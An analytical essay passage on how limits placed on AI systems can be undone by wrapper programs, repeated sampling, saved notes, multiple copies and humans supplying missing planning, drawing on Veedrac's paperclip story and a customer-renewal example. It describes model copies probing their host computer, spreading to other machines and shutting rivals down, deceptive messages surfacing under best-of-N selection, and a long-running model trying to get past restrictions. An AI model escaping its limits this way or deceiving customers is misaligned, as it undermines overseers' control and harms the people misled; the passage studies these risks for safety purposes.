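Leela's network has separate outputs for suggesting moves and evaluating positions, and these can conflict. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles where the network's middle layers found the winning move but its final output chose another, usually a quieter one. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's evaluation favoured the winning move. When the researchers shifted the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

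The network's caution resembles an inhibition, since it steers the choice away from a kind of move that the look-ahead favors but doesn't remove the ability to find such moves. The tree search that supplies Leela's training examples would give almost all its weight to the winning move in these puzzles, so adding it back would usually undo the caution. A developer who tests a cautious model by itself could therefore underestimate what it would do as part of a larger system.

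Richens and colleagues' method can reveal what a capable agent has learned about its environment, but not where the network stores it. Limits on a system's outputs don't require knowing this. A quantilizer's guarantee holds whatever happens inside the network, as long as the base distribution is trustworthy. But if the base distribution comes from a network that already plans, that network's ordinary proposals may include plans designers wanted to exclude.

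### A text predictor that proposes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 LessWrong story by Veedrac, shows how something outside a limited system might remove its limits. In the story, a designer has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human but believes that its weaknesses make it safe. The predictor has no goals or memory, can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time, and knows nothing about the computer it runs on.

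The designer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the designer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The story then describes what might happen if the designer ran the program.

| Step in the story | Limit that it undoes |
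|---|---|
| The program queries the model many times and tries every idea | The model can think only briefly about each request |
| Every request repeats the aim of getting the most paperclips by tomorrow | The model has no goals of its own |
| The program runs the code | The model only answers questions |
| One copy of the model suggests measuring the time left and telling later copies | The model has no memory between requests |
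| Some copies examine the computer they run on and pass on what they find | The model knows nothing about its own situation |
| One group of copies stores its results in a database | The model can't build on what it has already worked out |

The first step increases search power and the second supplies an objective. Running the code replaces prediction with trial and error, and the information about the computer makes later predictions more accurate. The copies then spread to other machines with a command they found in the computer's history. The group with the database shuts the others down. The objective ends tomorrow, but a day is long enough to benefit from extra machines that take minutes to acquire.

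The first three steps need only the program. The later ones require that many copies make good suggestions without any plan to coordinate them. According to the story, the code might crash or just order a lot of paperclips. As printed, the program misspells the name of the variable that holds each idea, so it would never pass an idea on.

In the story, the designer reads the program and decides not to run it, so the human check works. Veedrac argues that the danger would return in other forms. If the designer forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests using another model. If the model only gives advice on running a factory, it helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone. The factory example is hard to reconcile with the opening claim that people can always check the model's ideas.

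Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, which puts dangerous plans within reach, and that an agent is only one tool for carrying them out. One reader objected that the story presents its starting intuition as an argument. The reader took the story to imply that agency is independent of optimization power, which they thought clearly false on any reasonable definition.

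The objection is right about the general claim. Ngo's definition of agency includes considering a wide range of plans, so a more powerful search makes a system more agentic by definition. But the objection doesn't apply to the story's narrower claim that a capable system with little agency of its own can become part of an agent when someone adds a simple program.

### People who supply what a system lacks

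A person can supply a part that an AI system is missing. Carlsmith's 2021 report treats agentic planning and strategic awareness as properties of the AI system. One objection is that a capable system could be just as dangerous without either if a person who wanted power did the planning and understood the situation. For example, people did the planning for Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

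Suppose the developers of the renewal system have excluded customers' reactions to deadlines from its world model. A manager who knows how customers react can ask the system for 20 messages that mention a deadline and send the most alarming one. The manager's knowledge then replaces the missing part of the world model.

The limit still helps. A manager who reads one draft a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, while an automated search could compare 100,000. The manager also leaves a record of requests that an investigator can read, and the law already covers people who deceive customers. But these protections work only if somebody checks, and they are weakest when the person misusing the system is also in charge of checking.

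### What agent products add

A user can get around a cap on the number of plans by running the system repeatedly. In the renewal model, a system that considers only 10 candidates sends a deceptive message 0.9% of the time. If a user runs it 100 times and keeps the message with the highest predicted score, that message is the best of 1,000 candidates, and the chance that it is deceptive rises to 33%. The best honest message also improves, from 362 renewals to 430, so an honest user has a good reason to do this too.

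Some agent products now make repeated attempts at a task. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent released in 2025, can produce several solutions for the user to choose from. The programming tests by Yang and colleagues showed that a second attempt can help when there is a reliable way to choose between the two attempts. Xu and colleagues mention that GPT-5 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can vary how much reasoning they do for a request.

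Claude Code provides most of the other parts in the paperclip story. It runs commands on the user's computer, reads saved notes at the start of each session, and can start other copies of the model to work on parts of a task. Developers can also call it from their own programs. Normally, users decide which commands it may run without asking, so the check that worked in the story is still available. But approving every command is tedious, and some users turn the check off.

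Saved notes also weaken the limit set by a short horizon. A model trained to care only about the current session could still contribute to a project lasting months if a program kept the plan in a file and prompted the model for one step at a time. The model would have no reason of its own to gather resources for later sessions, but it might still do so if the plan included that step. The long-term objective would then be in the file and in whatever wrote it.

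Several copies of a model working together can have traits that no single copy has. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that a group trained mainly to cooperate could be a goal-directed agent even if none of its members were highly agentic. Competition between members during training would make the group less unified, but it might teach each member to seek influence over the others.

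Companies also have a commercial reason to build products that can do longer tasks, because a system that can finish a week's work is worth more than one that needs instructions every few minutes. A system that works for longer will meet more obstacles, as OpenAI found when its long-running model kept trying to get past restrictions.

### Why companies remove limits

In 2020, Ngo expected that if several kinds of training could produce very capable systems, economic incentives would push researchers towards the kinds that produce the most agentic ones, at least until those systems caused serious problems. The broader the task, the more valuable it is for a system to work out methods that nobody trained it to use. For example, a system that aims to help its users understand the world might be more useful than one that only answers their questions accurately.

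Ngo also thought that agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce them. He could imagine language models that have none of his six traits but can answer questions no human can. He thought most safety researchers would prefer to build less agentic systems first and use them to help make later ones safe.

Carlsmith agrees that AI companies are already aiming for most of what dangerous agency requires. A good AI employee has to make plans, carry them out and care about the results, whether it is running a science experiment or a company. But he thinks systems without the dangerous combination could probably still do a lot of useful intellectual work. These include systems that lack awareness of their own situation, that don't act on coherent plans, that don't aim at outcomes in the world, or that care only about the near future.

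His claim about what the systems can do is plausible for work such as checking proofs, but it doesn't address what customers will do with them. A company that sells a system without memory or tools can't stop customers from writing a program that supplies both. It could cap the number of requests or ban automated ones, but honest customers would lose most of the convenience they were paying for.
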